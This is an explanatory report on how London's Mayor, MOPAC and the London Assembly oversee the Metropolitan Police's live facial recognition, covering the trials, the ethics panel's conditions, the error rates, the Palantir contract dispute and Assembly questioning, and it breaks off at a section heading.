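# How London's Mayor and Assembly oversee the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition

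## Who oversees the Met, what powers they have, and how live facial recognition works

In live facial recognition (LFR), police cameras film everyone who walks along a stretch of street, and software compares each face with a list of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met, or MPS), London's main police force, began trialling LFR in 2016 and has used it in regular operations since early 2020.

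The Met answers to the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, who oversees it through the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC). Kaya Comer-Schwartz, the Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime, runs MOPAC on his behalf. The London Assembly, whose elected members are called Assembly Members (AMs), scrutinises the Mayor. They have powers over money, contracts and the force's priorities, and can ask questions in public, but none of them decides when the Met uses live facial recognition (LFR) cameras. Much of the argument about LFR at City Hall is about how far their powers extend.

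### An LFR deployment, step by step

The Met's policy on live facial recognition dates from September 2024. The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how a deployment works under that policy. Neither the Met nor the two claimants disputed this description.

The police start each deployment by choosing a set of face images, called the watchlist. According to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), the list covers about 17,000 people and draws mainly on custody photographs, because CCTV stills are not accurate enough. Software measures the features of every face on the list and records them as a set of numbers, called a biometric template.

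Officers then position a camera on a van or lamppost and put up signs, according to the government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition*. When someone walks through the area where the camera can get a reliable picture, the software makes a template of their face too, compares it with those on the watchlist and produces a similarity score. If the score passes the match threshold, which the police set in advance, the system alerts officers. Otherwise, it deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs their face on the operator's screen. The Met must delete the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the video within 31 days.

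A high threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people, and a low one does the reverse. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against LFR, notes that the police set the threshold themselves.

An alert is only a possible match. Specially trained officers compare the two pictures and decide whether the match is viable and whether to stop the person. Lindsey Chiswick, the senior Met official responsible for LFR, said that the system scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and gave 10 false alerts, and that no false alert had ever led to an arrest. That is a very low rate per face, but it doesn't show how many people on the watchlist the system missed, or what a false alert is like for the person who gets one. In February 2024, near London Bridge station, the software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with the watchlist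 entry for Thompson's brother. Holgate and Farbey record that officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, demanded proof of identity and threatened arrest when Thompson refused to give fingerprints.

The policy also limits where the Met may use LFR, to three situations:

- **Hotspots.** A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, falls in the top quarter for that part of London. The Met finds these areas by laying a fixed grid of hexagons over the map and scoring each one on the number of crimes, the harm they did and how often they happened. There are also hotspots for missing people.
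- **Protective security.** This covers critical infrastructure, and public events where the Met has intelligence of a likely threat to safety. The Met used LFR on this basis at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November.
- **Specific intelligence** that a person eligible for a watchlist is likely to be at a particular place.

Who may go on the list depends on the situation. For a crime hotspot, it can include people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, suspects in serious crimes, and suspects in the types of offence officers have named for that hotspot. The types they may name range from terrorism to theft.

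Met officers make all the decisions in this process, and none requires City Hall's sign-off. A group under a Deputy Assistant Commissioner considers bids to use live facial recognition at hotspots, and an authorising officer must conclude that each deployment is proportionate.

### Two other kinds of facial recognition

Besides LFR, the Met matches faces in two other ways. One is retrospective facial recognition, in which investigators search police image databases for a face from a photograph or video still after an event. The image often comes from CCTV or a witness's phone. The Met says a human always reviews any match. The force launched its current system in a reduced form that could search only part of its custody images.

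In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs one person with a handheld device to check their identity. The Met announced a six-month trial with a small number of trained users in frontline and custody roles.

Both methods start with someone the police are already interested in, whereas LFR takes a template from everyone who walks past, almost none of whom the police are looking for. This is why LFR has drawn most of the attention at City Hall.

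### Who does what at City Hall

Under the Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011, an elected person in each police area of England and Wales sets priorities for the police and holds them to account. This is the Mayor in London and usually a police and crime commissioner elsewhere.

MOPAC's *Scheme of Consent and Delegation* (2016) sets out which functions the Mayor must keep and which go to the deputy mayor. Only the Mayor can issue the Police and Crime Plan, which sets the Met's strategic objectives; recommend a new Commissioner (the head of the Met) to the Home Secretary; or suspend the Commissioner and call for their resignation. Removing a Commissioner also requires the Home Secretary's approval. The Mayor also agrees the police budget. The deputy mayor handles everything else and can, for example, ask the national police inspectorate to examine the Met.

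The Commissioner must "have regard to" the plan but does not have to obey it. The Mayor could write conditions for LFR into the plan and demand an explanation if the Met ignored them, but could not enforce them as orders.

Contracts are different because MOPAC, not the Met, is legally the contracting body. The deputy mayor must approve any Met business case for spending £500,000 or more, the procurement strategy for any contract of that size, and any request to put one out to tender. Requests to tender for smaller contracts also need approval "where there is a particular public interest". The deputy mayor may also call in any proposal to award a contract of £500,000 or more. The Met considers the £500,000 threshold too low. In a letter titled *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, Deputy Commissioner Jukes (2026) put it at 0.0125% of the Met's budget and asked for a review of the scheme,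 which had not been updated since 2016.

Two bodies have an advisory role but do not make decisions. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent group that the Mayor set up, advises City Hall on the ethics of policing and has reviewed LFR more than once. The London Policing Board, created after Baroness Casey's highly critical 2023 review of the Met, questions the force's leaders in public and brings in outside expertise.

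The Assembly scrutinises the Mayor and MOPAC, mostly through its Police and Crime Committee. The Committee can summon and question witnesses, request documents and publish reports with recommendations. The full Assembly can pass motions, but these do not bind the Mayor or the Met. In November 2025, for example, it voted ten to eight to call for the London Policing Board to be abolished, but the Board was still meeting in June 2026.

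### Operational independence and the observer's seat

In Britain, police chiefs rather than politicians decide how to carry out policing. This principle, called operational independence, is meant to stop elected leaders from directing the police against opponents or away from friends. The Mayor's office treats the use of LFR as one of these police decisions. Comer-Schwartz, answering a critical report by Zoë Garbett AM in April 2026, described it as a decision "solely" for the Met.

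The line between operational decisions and policy is open to argument. Stopping a particular man outside a station is plainly an operational matter, but scanning millions of faces a year looks more like policy. MOPAC accepted in its scheme that some operational decisions are significant enough, or "novel or contentious" enough, to go to the deputy mayor. That passage could be read as covering LFR, but the scheme mostly concerns money, contracts, property and staff, and its list of the deputy mayor's decisions doesn't mention police tactics. Casey found that the Met often invoked operational independence to shut down scrutiny.

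MOPAC officials sit as observers on the Met's Facial Recognition Technology Board, where, according to Comer-Schwartz, they offer support and "critical challenge". Observers can hear plans early, ask for evidence and report concerns to the deputy mayor, but they have no vote and cannot stop a deployment, remove a name from a watchlist or change the threshold.

### The Palantir refusal

In May 2026 the deputy mayor showed what MOPAC can do when the Met needs its consent. The Met wanted to buy software from Palantir, an American data analysis company, to automate intelligence work in criminal investigations. The contract, which did not involve LFR, was worth £25.3m for 2026-27, with an option for a second year at £24.8m.

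Comer-Schwartz, the deputy mayor, refused to approve the Met's deal with Palantir on 21 May. She wrote to the Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, that the Met's process had "not ensured, or demonstrated, value for money" (Hackney Citizen, *City Hall scraps Met Police deal with Palantir*, 2026). MOPAC complained that the Met had seriously considered only one supplier and had never obtained approval for its procurement strategy. The deputy mayor called this a "clear and serious breach" of procedure. MOPAC also doubted that the Met could afford the deal.

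Jukes rejected the charge. The Met had picked Palantir through a government purchasing framework, and a desk-based assessment had found only one product on it that met the force's needs. The Met expected savings of £75.5m over two years, about £25m more than the cost. MOPAC had also known of the plan from the start, since its representative attended the 31 March meeting where the Met's executive committee endorsed the approach. The representative did not object to running the purchase and MOPAC's approval process at the same time.

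The timeline attached to the Deputy Commissioner's letter supports both sides. It shows weeks of contact, including 49 written questions from MOPAC and a 16-page reply. It also shows that the Met had gone through the framework to a single supplier by 10 April, before the deputy mayor had approved any strategy. Under the scheme's wording, the approval should have come first.

On 10 April MOPAC's representative told the executive committee of concerns about the pace, but the committee conditionally approved the contract at the same meeting. MOPAC stopped the purchase six weeks later by withholding its consent. It has no such power over an LFR deployment, for which it has only its observer's seat.

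The Met had to shed 1,150 posts to balance its budget and had counted on the blocked Palantir software to cover about 500 of them. Jukes wrote that those 500 would now have to come from the front line, and Rowley spoke of up to 750 job cuts. When the Police and Crime Committee questioned the deputy mayor, Comer-Schwartz, on 17 June, its Conservative chair, Susan Hall, asked whether an apology would follow the cuts. "I make no apologies for making sure that we have the right oversight," Comer-Schwartz replied, according to the BBC's *Deputy mayor questioned over blocked Palantir deal*. The deputy mayor had not yet seen the Met's list of possible cuts. The Committee could do little more than ask for the list, and Hall (2026) wrote to request it in July.

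Sheera (2026), in *Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract*, reported in June that City Hall had approved a 12-month Palantir pilot worth about £2m after the refusal. Palantir meanwhile sued over the larger contract. Before the refusal, the Mayor's spokesperson had expressed concern about paying firms that act "contrary to London's values", and Palantir argued that this was the real reason for the decision and was unlawful. The two sides settled on 14 October. Prinsley (2026), in *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’*, put the reported cost to taxpayers at up to £3.3m. MOPAC stated that Palantir's values had not influenced the decision, and the company is free to bid again.

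The Met would likewise need the deputy mayor's approval to spend £500,000 or more on new LFR cameras or matching software. The deputy mayor could delay the purchase or insist on a proper competition between suppliers. The power does not cover equipment the Met already has, or how often and against whom officers use it. The settlement also suggests that a refusal is safest when it rests on procurement rules, governance and value for money. A refusal based on objections to face scanning itself would probably be harder to defend, though nobody has tested that.

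### What the Assembly found about MOPAC's oversight

In the same month as the refusal, the London Assembly's Police and Crime Committee published *Oversight of Met police culture* (2026), a report on its inquiry into whether MOPAC was driving reform after the Casey review. The report covers racism, misconduct and other cultural problems, and none of its eight recommendations mentions facial recognition. The Committee concluded that MOPAC's oversight was improving but was "not yet strong enough" to secure the depth and pace of change the Met needed.

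Part of the problem was the information available to MOPAC. Andy George, president of the National Black Police Association, told the Committee that MOPAC relies largely on material the Met itself produces and frames. Abimbola Johnson, who chairs the Independent Scrutiny and Oversight Board, gave the example of a stop and search pilot the Met launched in June 2023 with a promise to share interim analysis. The data came out only well after the pilot had ended, and the full evaluation followed in October 2025. MOPAC's staff also appeared to lack the detailed figures.

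Other witnesses were more positive about the system. Gavin Stephens, a chief constable, called the Met "probably one of the most scrutinised organisations in the world". Kenny Bowie, MOPAC's director of strategy, said MOPAC's complaint reviews had led the Met to reopen investigations into serious criminal allegations.

The weakness over information probably applies to LFR too, at least in part. When Comer-Schwartz, the deputy mayor, defended the Met's openness about the technology in April 2026, the evidence was the force's own policy, deployment records and annual report. But on bias, the deputy mayor could cite tests of the software by an outside body, the National Physical Laboratory.

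The Committee also found little evidence that the London Policing Board had directly influenced decisions at the Met, and asked the Board to publish an annual review of its impact. Hall and a fellow Conservative, Emma Best, wanted the Mayor to set the Board formal targets and consider dissolving it if it missed them.

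## 2016 to February 2020: the trials, the ethics panel's five conditions and Siân Berry's objections

The Met ran ten trials of live facial recognition (LFR) between August 2016 and February 2019. The trials were also police operations, because the watchlists held real people of interest to the police and officers could stop anyone the software matched. Fussey and Murray (2019) gave the watchlist size and number of alerts for each trial in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*. They watched the last six trials as part of a University of Essex project, partly from inside the control rooms.

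| Trial | Date | Watchlist size | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival | 28–29 August 2016 | 266 | 1 |
| Notting Hill Carnival | 27–28 August 2017 | 528 | 96 |
| Remembrance Sunday | 12 November 2017 | 42 | 7 |
| Humberside port | 13–14 June 2018 | 144 | 0 |
| Stratford | 28 June 2018 | 489 | 5 |
| Stratford | 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 |
| Soho | 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 |
| Soho | 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 |
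| Romford | 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 |
| Romford | 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 |

City Hall and the Met said the trials took place "across London", although one was at a port in the north of England.

The watchlists grew from hundreds of faces to thousands. The trial figures don't support the argument, made by some of the Met's planners, that a longer list would produce more matches. A list of 528 produced 96 alerts at the 2017 Carnival, while a list of 2,226 produced five on the first day in Soho. Crowd density and hours of filming also affected the totals, and the Met changed its matching software early on and brought in better cameras for Romford.

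Londoners had little chance to learn about the early trials. The Met did not publish detailed information on its website until about mid-July 2018, after five of the ten trials. It was more open from then on, usually issuing press releases several days ahead, knowing that this gave opponents time to organise protests, and letting critical politicians into the control room. At Stratford, the Met cited a "community impact assessment" to support its claim that LFR reassured local people. Its planners had compiled the assessment from police statistics and intelligence, without consulting the community.

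### The Assembly asks for a suspension

In February 2018, after the first three trials, the Assembly's GLA Oversight Committee wrote to the Mayor. Its chair, Len Duvall AM, called it "extremely disappointing" that the Met had tested the technology at the Carnival with so little public engagement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mayor Urged to Halt “Intrusive” Met Facial Recognition Trials*, Duvall saw a strong case for halting the trials until the government or MOPAC drew up a legal framework. The letter also urged the Mayor to press ministers for their long-delayed biometrics strategy. The Committee had wanted MOPAC to consult the public before the trials resumed, according to the London Assembly's *Statement on facial recognition technology*.

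The Mayor replied on 5 March. According to Biometric Update's *London Policing Ethics Panel to review use of facial recognition*, the Met was working on an engagement strategy and would set up a governance board, and Sophie Linden, then deputy mayor, would keep working with the force during the trials. The Mayor also promised a review by the London Policing Ethics Panel. Duvall called this "good news", but it was much less than the Committee had asked for. The trials continued in June, still without a specific law.

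The review formally began on 16 March, when the Mayor appointed Suzanne Shale, an ethics consultant, to chair the panel. The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel to consider use of facial recognition technologies* (2018) described the work as part of a wider look at digital policing. The other three members were a professor of bioethics, an executive with a medical and legal background, and a professor of philosophy and law.

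### The panel's first report, July 2018

The panel found the legal basis for LFR unclear and recommended that the Met publish its view of the law before holding another trial. The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018) lists the panel's other recommendations, which were mostly about being open with the public. The panel said the Met should explain what the trials were meant to find out, choose sites that would not look biased against particular communities, and set out how it would decide on future use. It also said the Met should tell people that officers would not treat a refusal to be scanned as suspicious.

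Linden promised to oversee the changes. Ivan Balhatchet, the officer leading the trials, said the Met had already made some of them and would make the rest by the end of July. He conceded that there was "currently no specific legal framework" for the technology.

The panel seems to have had a quick effect on the legal question. Its report came out on 20 July, the Met's statement of its legal powers is dated 23 July, and the next trial was on 26 July. The Met seems less likely to have followed the panel's advice about people who avoided the cameras. Fussey and Murray, who watched one trial before the panel's report and five after it, recorded that officers stopped or scanned some people because they had avoided the cameras.

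### The five conditions

The panel's final report followed on 29 May 2019. It concluded that the ethical problems did "not amount to reasons not to use LFR at all", but that the police should use it only if they could meet five conditions. The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) published the conditions without spelling out what would count as proof. In substance they are as follows, with the kind of evidence that each would seem to need:

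1. The overall benefits to public safety must outweigh any public distrust of the technology. The Met would have to show what LFR achieves that ordinary policing does not, and how its use affects trust, especially among people who already trust the police least.
2. There must be evidence that LFR will not produce gender or racial bias in policing operations. A laboratory test of the software would not be enough. Even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, officers might stop some groups more often because of who is on the watchlist or where the cameras stand.
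3. Someone must assess and authorise each deployment, to ensure that it is necessary and proportionate for a specific policing purpose. This calls for a written case each time, including why a less intrusive method would not do.
4. Operators must have training in the risks of the software and understand that they are accountable. Training records would help here, but so would figures on how often operators accept a false alert.
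5. The Met and MOPAC must both develop strict guidelines that balance the benefits of deployments against the intrusion on the public. The evidence would be the rules themselves, from City Hall as well as from the police.

The panel also advised against further trials until the Met had reviewed two independent technical evaluations and was confident that it could meet the conditions, which left the police to make the first judgement on whether they could. The Guardian's *Facial recognition must not introduce gender or racial bias, police told* (2019) reported that the panel also wanted the trial data and evaluations published. The panel drew up 14 questions for the Met to answer before trying out any new technology.

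On the day the report was published, Linden said City Hall would "ensure the panel's recommendations are addressed before further deployment". The Met also welcomed the report, but treated the conditions as advice. Its statement, which appears in Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Mets trial* (2019), described them as ones that the force "may wish to adopt". Linden's wording was firmer but still left room for argument, since a police force can address a recommendation without meeting it.

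### What Londoners told the panel

The panel surveyed a weighted sample of 1,092 Londoners. About 57% found police use of LFR acceptable in general, and 83% found it acceptable for finding serious offenders. Half thought it would make them feel safer. More than a third worried about their privacy, and only 56% trusted the police to handle their personal data lawfully. Almost half expected the police to collect more information about some groups than others.

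Overall acceptance exceeded 50% because of older respondents. It was 45% among those aged 16 to 24, 48% among those aged 25 to 39, 62% among those aged 40 to 54 and 66% among those over 55. Black and Asian respondents were less accepting than white respondents.

Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford (2020) later used the survey to study why people accepted or rejected LFR. Concern about privacy mattered most, but people who trusted the police were much less troubled by it. Trust also predicted acceptance far better than worry about crime did. The first condition is therefore harder to meet than it appears from the headline figures. If acceptance depends mainly on trust in the police, showing that LFR catches criminals may do little to win over people who lack that trust.

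### The Essex study

In July 2019 Fussey and Murray published their findings on the six trials they had watched. The system produced 46 alerts. They analysed 42, leaving out three that came before officers were in place on the street and one because the system had matched the same man twice in an afternoon.

Officers in the control room dismissed 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible. They believed the other 26 and tried to stop the people flagged, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people whose identity they checked, eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not. By the study's count, eight of the 42 alerts, or 19%, were verifiably correct.

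Officers had to assemble the watchlists by hand from several databases, sometimes by taking screenshots, and could not keep them up to date. In some cases the system flagged a person over a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for a lesser offence that would probably not have put them on the list.

Fussey and Murray concluded that a court might well rule the trials unlawful. Under human rights law, an interference with privacy must have a clear basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society". No statute explicitly authorised LFR, and the Met relied mainly on general powers that Fussey and Murray thought too vague for people to foresee how the police would use the technology. The force had not shown why it needed LFR rather than some other method, or set clear criteria for the watchlist. Fussey and Murray offered the Met a chance to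 reply before publication, but it declined.

The finding covers only how the Met ran its trials, and the study expressly drew no conclusion about the legality of police facial recognition in general. In September 2019 the High Court ruled that similar tests by South Wales Police were lawful, which strengthened the Met's argument until the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in August 2020.

### Why the error rates differ so much

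Big Brother Watch calculated from police figures that 96% of the Met's matches in eight deployments between 2016 and 2018 were wrong (Walawalkar, 2019, *Facial Recognition Must Not Create Gender Or Racial Bias*). The Met's later figure of 10 false alerts in more than 3 million scans gives an error rate of about 0.0003%. The deployments and software differ, but much of the gap arises because Big Brother Watch divided errors by the number of matches, while the Met divides them by the number of faces scanned.

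Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and three of them are on the watchlist. The system spots two of the three and wrongly flags ten of the others, or about one in a thousand. The false alerts amount to 0.1% of faces scanned but 83% of all alerts (10 out of 12). Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because hardly anyone in the crowd is on the watchlist, so even a very small error rate per face can produce more false alerts than true ones.

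The rate per face is the chance that the system will flag a passer-by by mistake. The rate per alert is the better guide to whether a stop is justified, because it shows how far an officer can trust an alert.

The share of alerts that were false is also uncertain. In the Essex data, officers dismissed 38% of alerts as false, and 64% of the people they then checked had been wrongly matched. Checks verified 19% of alerts as correct, but some of the other 81% may have been correct too. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers dismissed or the four who disappeared, so some of them may have been on the list.

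The 64% figure reflects officers' judgement as much as the software's accuracy, because officers had already looked at those pictures and judged them good matches. Fussey and Murray called human judgement of the alerts "extremely unreliable", although officers became slightly more sceptical in the later trials.

### King's Cross and the wrong answer

In July 2019 Siân Berry, a Green Assembly Member and co-leader of her party, asked the Mayor whether the Met had worked with private organisations on facial recognition, after reports that police in Manchester had done so at a shopping centre. In August it emerged that the owners of the King's Cross estate, 67 acres of shops and offices largely open to the public, had been scanning visitors' faces.

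The Mayor wrote to Argent, the developer, to ask for reassurance that the use of facial recognition at King's Cross was legal, and called for new laws on the technology, according to ITPro's *Sadiq Khan concerned over facial recognition at King's Cross*. The developers replied that they were introducing an upgraded system to pick out "flagged" people, such as missing persons and past offenders. City A.M.'s *King’s Cross ditches facial recognition technology after watchdog savaged plans* reported that they later denied they would bring the cameras back.

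In late August the Mayor replied to Berry that the Met "has not worked with any retailers or private sector organisations" that used LFR, the Enfield Independent reported. He corrected this on 4 September, saying the Met had "just now" informed him that its original information was wrong and that it had shared images with the King's Cross owners, The Register (2019) reported.

Local officers had made the King's Cross arrangement, which ran from May 2016 to March 2018, and the Met's central team said it had only just learned of it. The force apologised to the Mayor and the Assembly and banned local agreements on LFR, according to Silicon UK's *Met Police ‘Provided Seven Images’ For King’s Cross Face Recognition Scheme*. It had shared only seven images, but Big Brother Watch's *Met Police has no record of facial matches at King’s Cross development* noted in October 2019 that the force had no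 record of whether they had produced any matches or led to police action.

The Mayor attributed the wrong answer to a lack of communication between the local officers and whoever at the Met had briefed MOPAC. The episode still exposed a weakness in City Hall's oversight, because the Mayor had relied on the Met both for his flat denial to an elected member and for the correction. Berry asked him in public whether he and MOPAC were being "pro-active enough and curious enough" to find such problems before the police came across them. The Mayor said that he was aware of the issues, and that the Met had approached its own use of LFR properly by holding ten pilots, according to OnLondon's *Can we have trust in the Metropolitan Police*. He apologised to Berry for the wrong answer and promised Assembly Members a report on how it happened.

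### Berry's case against the launch

Berry had followed the trials since 2016 and watched some of them on the street. After the Essex study, she raised LFR with the Mayor in August 2019, with the deputy mayor and the Deputy Commissioner in September, and with both the Mayor and Commissioner Cressida Dick at a meeting that autumn. The Camden New Journal's *Police told to ‘take a breath' over facial recognition technology* reports that she argued there that the police should have held more open discussion before introducing a series of new tactics, including LFR.

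In January 2020 the Met announced that it would start using LFR in regular operations. Berry replied in *Met facial recognition roll out is yet another infringement of basic rights* that the trials had shown the technology was ineffective and that the police had used it in a way that "abused Londoners' human rights". She also accused the Met of ignoring assurances that it would not deploy LFR until it had overcome the legal and ethical barriers. When the first operational deployment began in Stratford on 11 February, she added in the London Assembly's *Met facial going live today ‘yet another infringement of basic rights’* (2020) that the Met was going ahead "without satisfying the conditions" set by the ethics panel. Her statement quoted Dick's 2018 remark that it was "never for the police to decide where the slider should sit" between security and privacy.

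Some of this goes further than the evidence. The Essex study said it was "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, which is weaker than saying that they abused human rights. Berry also described the assurances as ruling out further use without new regulation. The only assurance she quoted, the Mayor's from August 2019, repeated Linden's promise that the panel's recommendations would be "addressed" and did not mention new regulation.

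The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said the Met was taking steps to reduce intrusion and comply with data protection law. But it called for a binding statutory code "as a matter of priority", according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics and information commissioners criticize live facial recognition deployment across London*.

### Had the Met met the conditions?

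Berry's objection on the first condition, which weighed benefit against distrust, was well founded. The Met had designed its trials mainly to test the technology, and Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for measuring how useful it was to the police. Eight verified matches over six deployments are weak evidence of a large gain in public safety. The Met could point to majority support in the survey, but not among Londoners under 40.

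Bias is harder to judge because the 22 identity checks in the Essex study are far too few to compare error rates between men and women or between ethnic groups. They therefore support neither Berry nor the Met on this point. The independent evaluations could help assess the software's accuracy, but the panel had asked about bias in policing operations, which also depends on the Met's choice of watchlists and locations.

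The Met could meet the third condition, on authorising each deployment, through better procedures. Its paperwork for the trials had been inadequate, with little on alternatives or on how serious an offence had to be to justify a deployment. That does not prove that the case for the Stratford deployment in February 2020 had the same faults. The Met's current policy requires an authorising officer to find each deployment proportionate, but it dates from 2024.

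The fourth condition, on training, has a similar weakness. Officers in the trials had been wrong about most of the people they stopped and checked, and the researchers saw a presumption in favour of stopping people. Yet the condition requires operators to understand the risks and their own accountability, without setting a standard of accuracy. The Met could formally meet it by running a training course, even if officers' judgement did not improve.

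The fifth condition required guidelines from City Hall's policing office, MOPAC, as well as from the Met. Later in 2020 Berry and Caroline Pidgeon, another long-standing member of the Police and Crime Committee, wrote to the Commissioner with questions that strict public guidelines should have settled. Pidgeon's *Rolling out live facial recognition is hasty and totally inappropriate* lists them. The two members asked who could go on a watchlist besides people wanted for serious crimes, terrorism suspects and high-risk missing people, and whether the three national watchdogs for biometrics, surveillance cameras and data protection had each supported the launch. They also asked the Met to commit to not using LFR at protests or public events.

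## 2020 to 2025: growing use and what Assembly Members learned by asking

After the first operation in Stratford, the Met deployed LFR only twice more in 2020 and not at all in 2021, most likely because of the pandemic. Use then grew quickly. Zoë Garbett, a Green who succeeded Berry on the Assembly, tracked it through the data the Met publishes. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, gives these totals:

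| Year | Deployments | Average gap between deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 122 days |
| 2021 | 0 | – |
| 2022 | 6 | 61 days |
| 2023 | 23 | 16 days |
| 2024 | 180 | 2 days |
| 2025 | 231 | 1.6 days |

Green researchers at City Hall had earlier counted four deployments in 2020 and five in 2022, but the same total of 212 up to the end of 2024 (London Assembly, *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place*, 2025).

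The number of faces scanned also rose, and after 2024 it grew much faster than the number of deployments. Byline Times (2023) found through freedom of information requests that by early November 2023 the Met had scanned almost a quarter of a million faces that year. The Met scanned 891,748 faces in 2024, or about 5,000 per deployment, and more than 3 million in the year to September 2025, or about 15,000 per deployment.

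In March 2025 the Met announced that Croydon would get London's first fixed LFR cameras. They went into use that October on lampposts and other street furniture at either end of North End, a pedestrianised road in the town centre. According to the engineering society IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*, police can monitor the feeds remotely but switch the cameras on only when officers are present. The Met credited the cameras with more than 100 arrests in three months. Garbett objected that the force had never formally evaluated LFR, and that people were less likely to notice a deployment without a van in the street. Croydon councillors told her that the Met had not held the consultation it had promised.

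The Met also decided in summer 2025 to more than double how often it used LFR. Garbett called for "a proper pause and review", while Gareth Roberts, the Liberal Democrats' policing lead on the Assembly, said the force should wait for a national legal framework, according to Hackney Citizen's *'Treating us all as suspects'*. That August the Met put cameras on the routes to and from the Notting Hill Carnival, but not inside its boundaries. Garbett asked where those boundaries lay, since the Carnival spreads across west London, and said it was "shocking" to choose an event with anti-racist roots.

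Assembly Members never got the promise that Berry and Pidgeon asked for in 2020, that the Met would keep LFR away from protests and public events. When Caroline Russell, another Green member, asked the Mayor in June 2023 about its use at Pride, he would not rule it out (London Assembly, 2023). In November 2025 Rowley told the Assembly that the Met had not yet used LFR at a protest and that he would be "nervous about the chilling effects". But he did not rule out using it at a violent protest that many wanted people were likely to attend.

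### The cost nobody could give

In February 2020 Berry asked the Mayor what every deployment so far had cost, including officers, equipment and evaluation. He answered that it was impossible to say because the Met had drawn on existing budgets and had not set aside a specific one.

In July 2024 Garbett (2024) asked for a table of yearly costs and for the number of officers and hours a single deployment takes. The Mayor replied that LFR supports wider police operations, so "specific costs are not collated", and that the Met does not record the hours. Garbett also asked for a total, an average and the number of officers on one date. In September the Met said it could not give exact figures because of the "dynamic nature" of deployments.

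The Met's reply is somewhat persuasive about total cost. Officers at a deployment also patrol and deal with other crimes, so it is hard to say how much of their time to charge to LFR. But the reply doesn't explain why the Met cannot say how many officers attended on a given day.

Garbett then asked about the business case, and in March 2025 the Mayor told her that the Met had never submitted one. He said this was "likely to be because any spend on this did not constitute new investment". The word "likely" suggests that City Hall was working out the reason afterwards. The deputy mayor must approve any Met business case for £500,000 or more, and in 2023 the Met estimated its spending on LFR software and hardware at £500,000. That estimate may combine several smaller purchases, and it excludes staff, which could well cost more.

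In January 2021 the deputy mayor allowed the Met to seek a supplier for a new retrospective facial recognition system, which searches police databases after an event (MOPAC, 2021). A second decision, MOPAC's *Retrospective Facial Recognition System*, awarded Northgate Public Services a contract of up to four years, at a cost of up to £3,084,000. Computer Weekly dated the approval to the end of August 2021. In the decision form, MOPAC said it expected "significant savings" in the time officers spend identifying people from images.

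The project then went over budget, and in December 2023 the deputy mayor approved up to £3.242m more, which took revenue funding to £5.193m according to MOPAC's *PCD 1531 Retrospective Facial Recognition*. The reasons given in the signed form were "unforeseen complexity" and the need to get an early version into use (MOPAC, 2023). MOPAC's approval did not keep the cost down, but Londoners could see the price, the supplier and the overrun. In answer to freedom of information requests, the Met named its LFR supplier, the Japanese company NEC, and disclosed the 2023 estimate for equipment. But it had submitted no business case to MOPAC for LFR, which scans far more people who are not suspects, so Londoners had no comparable account of what LFR would cost and what it should achieve.

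### Watchlists, warnings and stops

In July 2023, Russell asked about watchlists and learned that the Met draws each one from a wider pool of wanted people, taking account of the deployment's intelligence, purpose and location. Chiswick had also called each watchlist "bespoke" in evidence to a UK parliamentary committee. But that December, senior officers told a House of Lords committee that they chose images by the crime category attached to a person's photo, without assessing the threat each person posed in that setting, according to Computer Weekly's *Police defend facial recognition target selection to Lords*.

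Both descriptions could be true, because officers can pick different categories for each place and still put thousands of people on the list without considering them one by one. Watchlists often ran to more than 14,000 people, many of them not wanted for arrest. Garbett raised this in a question in July 2024, arguing that a list so long could justify putting cameras almost anywhere in London.

She also found that nearly every watchlist was longer than the one before, and suspected that the Met was adding names to a standing list. On 18 July 2024 there were nearly 50 faces on the watchlist for every face the cameras scanned in five hours. These figures suggest she may be right, but the lists would also grow if more people fit the Met's categories. Comparing the names on lists for different boroughs would show which explanation is correct, but the Met deletes each list within 24 hours.

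Each watchlist also included an average of 105 people under 18, according to figures the Met gave Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit, in December 2025. Garbett concluded that thousands of children may have been on the lists, but the average cannot show this because the same child may appear on many of them. The Met was unable to give a total.

Caroline Pidgeon questioned both the Commissioner and the deputy mayor about LFR in the Police and Crime Committee. Her *Important questions on live facial recognition technology* records her demand that information about LFR be easy to find, but not their replies. Russell (2023) pointed out that at 3.47pm on 20 April 2023 the police in Camden and Islington tweeted about a deployment starting only 13 minutes later. Russell also asked whether anyone had consulted the community or the council. The Met now says it publicises the date, time and place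 of each deployment in advance.

In November 2024 Garbett asked whether people stopped because of LFR could have a written record, for example to explain why they were late for work. The Mayor said the police have no duty to make a record when they stop and speak to someone, whether or not LFR prompted the stop. By Garbett's count, officers in 2025 stopped 925 people after an alert and took no further action, compared with 1,130 they arrested. Most of the 925 were probably correctly identified, since watchlists include people under court orders whom officers only want to check. But without a record, a person who wants to complain has little evidence, and outsiders cannot examine whom the police stopped or for how long.

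### A new deputy mayor

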